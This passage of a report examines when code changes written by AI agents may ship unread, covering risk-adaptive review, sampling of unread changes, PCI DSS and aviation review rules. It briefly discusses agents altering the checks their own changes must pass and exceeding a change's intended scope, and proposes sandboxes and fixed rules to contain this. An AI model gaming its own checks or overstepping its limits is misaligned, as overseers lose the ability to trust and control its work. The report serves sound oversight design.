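If the answers are yes, yes, yes and no, the team can release the change without reading it line by line. If any answer differs, a person needs to read the change, because the other answers can't make up for it. Even a perfect oracle can't check code that doesn't run, and a fast rollback doesn't help if nobody notices the failure.

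A team can sometimes remove the need for a human to read the code. It could set the clock forward to test code that runs only at year-end, or hold refunds for an hour while software compares the amounts with those from the old version.

The rule gives different results for four changes the shop might make:

| Change | Trustworthy oracle? | Exercised soon? | Can the team undo it? | Could the author alter the check? | Who reads it |
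|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faster refund calculation | Yes, the old version | Yes, except at year end | Yes, if the shop holds refunds for an hour | No | Nobody, once a test covers year end |
| New wording on the refund page | No | Yes | Mostly | No | Someone reads the page, not the code |
| A "stay logged in" option | Only for ordinary logins | Not by attackers | No | Yes, if the login code keeps its own records | A person reads the code |
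| A database migration | Partly | Yes, on every record at once | Only while the old records exist | Yes, if the agent writes the comparison | A person reads the code |

The faster calculation is a performance rewrite, like the change with eight faults, but it covers only the arithmetic. The rule sorts changes by their intended purpose, and an agent can do more than intended. The team therefore needs an automatic check that an unread change stays within its limits. This change should edit only the calculation and add no logging, database writes or calls to other services. Datadog's sandbox enforced such limits.

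New wording can cause harm without raising any error rate. If the agent writes that customers have 90 days to return an item when the shop allows 30, customers may hold the shop to the promise. Someone who knows the policy can check the page in seconds without seeing any code.

For the login change, the team can test that the right password works and a wrong one doesn't, but they can't list every way around the login. An attacker may not try one for months, and by then the agent's mistake could have exposed thousands of accounts.

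A migration changes how a database stores its records. It often runs once on all of them, so a canary that exposes only 1% of records may not be possible. The code is usually short but can do a lot of damage, so it is worth having a person read it. The team should also rehearse the migration on a copy of the database and compare totals before and after, such as the number and value of refunds. If the team keeps the old records for a month, only their final deletion is irreversible.

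The agent shouldn't answer the four questions about its own change. A team can use fixed rules to answer many of them based on the files the change edits, much as RADAR's tiers exclude some code regardless of its risk score. When an answer is unclear, a person should read the change.

Duplicated logic can pass all four questions. Osmani decides how much review a change needs partly by how long the code will live and how many people must understand it, and both matter for duplicated logic. A team could also read a random sample of its unread changes after release. If a sample of 300 contains no serious faults, the 95% upper limit on the share of unread changes with such a fault is about 1%, by the rule of three. If readers notice only half of these faults, the limit is about 2%.

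### Published alternatives

Bhati calls this general approach risk-adaptive review. Each type of change has its own set of gates, such as tests, security scans and human approval, and a change must pass every gate in its set. Database migrations and changes to login or payments might need many gates. Bhati sorts changes by factors such as the likely consequences of a failure, whether the team can reverse them, and how sensitive the data is.

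It is unclear whether this lets more faults through. Bhati reports no new experiments and lists the question as open. The number of sorting errors also grows with the number of changes. If the sorting misses one dangerous change in ten, a team that makes ten times as many changes will release ten times as many dangerous ones unread.

A team can also start reading less code without deciding to. Osmani cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, changes merged without any review rose by 31.3%, and incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%. Osmani thinks reviewers couldn't keep up. The figures are a reason for a team to record why it left each change unread, though they don't show that the missing reviews caused the incidents.

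Martin goes further and reads requirements instead of code, starting from the rule "I will not read a line of this code". Martin writes down what users need and tries the finished program as a user would. For a live sports score service, the requirements cover whether the scores match the game, whether any passwords leak into the logs, and whether responses arrive within 200 milliseconds. Agents write the tests, and Martin doesn't read those line by line either. Several AI models review each change, one seeing only the edits, another the whole codebase, and another only the specification.

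This would catch the shop's logging fault, because one of the requirements is about logs. But Martin admits that the reviewing models can all make the same mistake if the specification is wrong, and that nobody has solved how to keep requirements accurate at this speed. Martin also accepts a little more downtime as a tradeoff. That is reasonable for sports scores, but downtime isn't the main danger when a program handles private data.

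Some organisations require people to review all AI-written code. The security company atsec tells employees to check all AI-generated output, including code, in detail before using it, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *The AI Exchange*. Kamalı and colleagues instead want reviewers to supervise AI agents that do much of the inspection, with people still making the key decisions so that somebody understands the change and is accountable for it.

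Requiring a person to read every change takes a lot of time. Suppose a company's agents produce 40 changes each working day, averaging 200 lines. Reading them at 200 lines an hour takes 200 hours a week. If each reviewer spends six hours a week on review, the company needs about 33 reviewers. If only five changes a day need a reader, it needs about four. A company that can't find 33 reviewers but still requires every change to be read will either slow its agents down or get approvals from people who haven't really read the code.

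Risk-adaptive review is the most convincing of these positions for most teams, and they can combine it with parts of the others. People can read the code closely when a change is dangerous, and read the requirements and checks instead of the code for the rest. Slowing the agents down makes more sense where almost every change is dangerous.

### What payment-card rules require

Some teams are bound by outside rules on code review. Businesses that store, process or transmit payment-card data must follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024), which card companies enforce through contracts. Its code review rules cover custom software on any system that handles card data or connects to one that does, so they could well apply to the shop's refund service.

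Under PCI DSS requirement 6.2.3, the business must review this software before releasing it and correct any vulnerabilities it finds. The review must check that the code follows secure coding guidelines and look for existing and emerging vulnerabilities. It may use "either manual or automated processes, or a combination of both", so a human doesn't have to read every line.

If people do the review, requirement 6.2.3.1 calls for a reviewer who knows secure coding and did not write the code, and for management to approve the change before release. Someone formally responsible for releases can give that approval if they neither wrote nor reviewed the code.

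However the business reviews its code, it must get each production change approved by authorised parties, document the approval, test the change's effect on security and have a procedure for returning to a secure state. It must also separate people's roles so that only reviewed and approved changes reach production.

A canary can't satisfy the review requirement because it starts after release. Replay and fuzzing can run before release, and the standard's guidance suggests checking a program's behaviour for logical vulnerabilities. But neither method shows whether the code follows secure coding guidelines. The guidance also recommends looking for hidden features and for sensitive data in logs, which runtime checks often miss.

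An AI reviewer that reads the code could do the review under the wording of 6.2.3, but it probably can't give the final approval. The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles*, which is guidance and not a requirement, advises against using AI for management-level approvals, because an AI system can't accept responsibility. It also advises businesses against fully automating the path from writing software to deploying it.

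AI may inform a person's decision, though, and the person may not have to decide each case separately. In an example about installing security patches, the guidance allows anything from one blanket approval to a separate approval for each system, depending on the risk. It is less clear whether a blanket approval could cover a whole class of code changes. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) rules out AI as the assessor, so a human assessor would have to judge the evidence.

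PCI DSS also prohibits replaying real card numbers in a test environment unless that environment has the same protection as the live one. It requires the business to remove test accounts before a system goes into production, which makes it harder to fuzz the live refund service safely.

### What aviation rules require

Aircraft software faces stricter rules. The main standard, DO-178C, sorts software into levels by how badly a failure could affect the aircraft. Holloway and Graydon (2018) explain in *Explicate ’78* that level A is the most critical and has the most rigorous objectives, while level E has none. In the circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US aviation regulator, the FAA, accepts the standard as one way, but not the only way, to comply with its rules. A company that chooses it should meet every objective for its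 software's level.

AdaCore's *A Fresh Take on DO-178C Software Reviews* (2024) counts 31 objectives for reviews and analyses of requirements, design, source code and tests. A conventional project would meet at least 29 of them by review. Sixteen need checking by someone other than the developer at level A, seven at level B, and none at levels C and D. AdaCore, which sells tools for this kind of software, notes that a tool can sometimes replace the independent checker and that mathematical proof can replace some reviews.

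These duties apply even to software with a good service record. When a company wants to reuse older approved software, the FAA expects the company to examine how that software performed in earlier installations. If the company modifies the software, it must also analyse the effects of the change and do whatever verification the analysis calls for. Evidence like that from a canary release can therefore support approval of a changed program, but it can't replace the verification.

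In principle, an AI reviewer could do the required review. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, says a tool may not need formal qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its output. A company that relies on the output without that verification should qualify the tool to a standard that matches the risk. An AI reviewer would therefore need qualification if it replaced the human reviewer, but might not if it only added comments to a complete human review.

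Qualifying an AI reviewer may be difficult. ELISA is a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. Its workshop slides, *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), note that AI results are probabilistic, whereas a qualified tool is expected to behave predictably. They also raise the question of whether anyone can estimate how many faults an AI tool would miss. The slides conclude that a human must stay involved until the qualification standard changes, though they are a work in progress and not a regulator's ruling.
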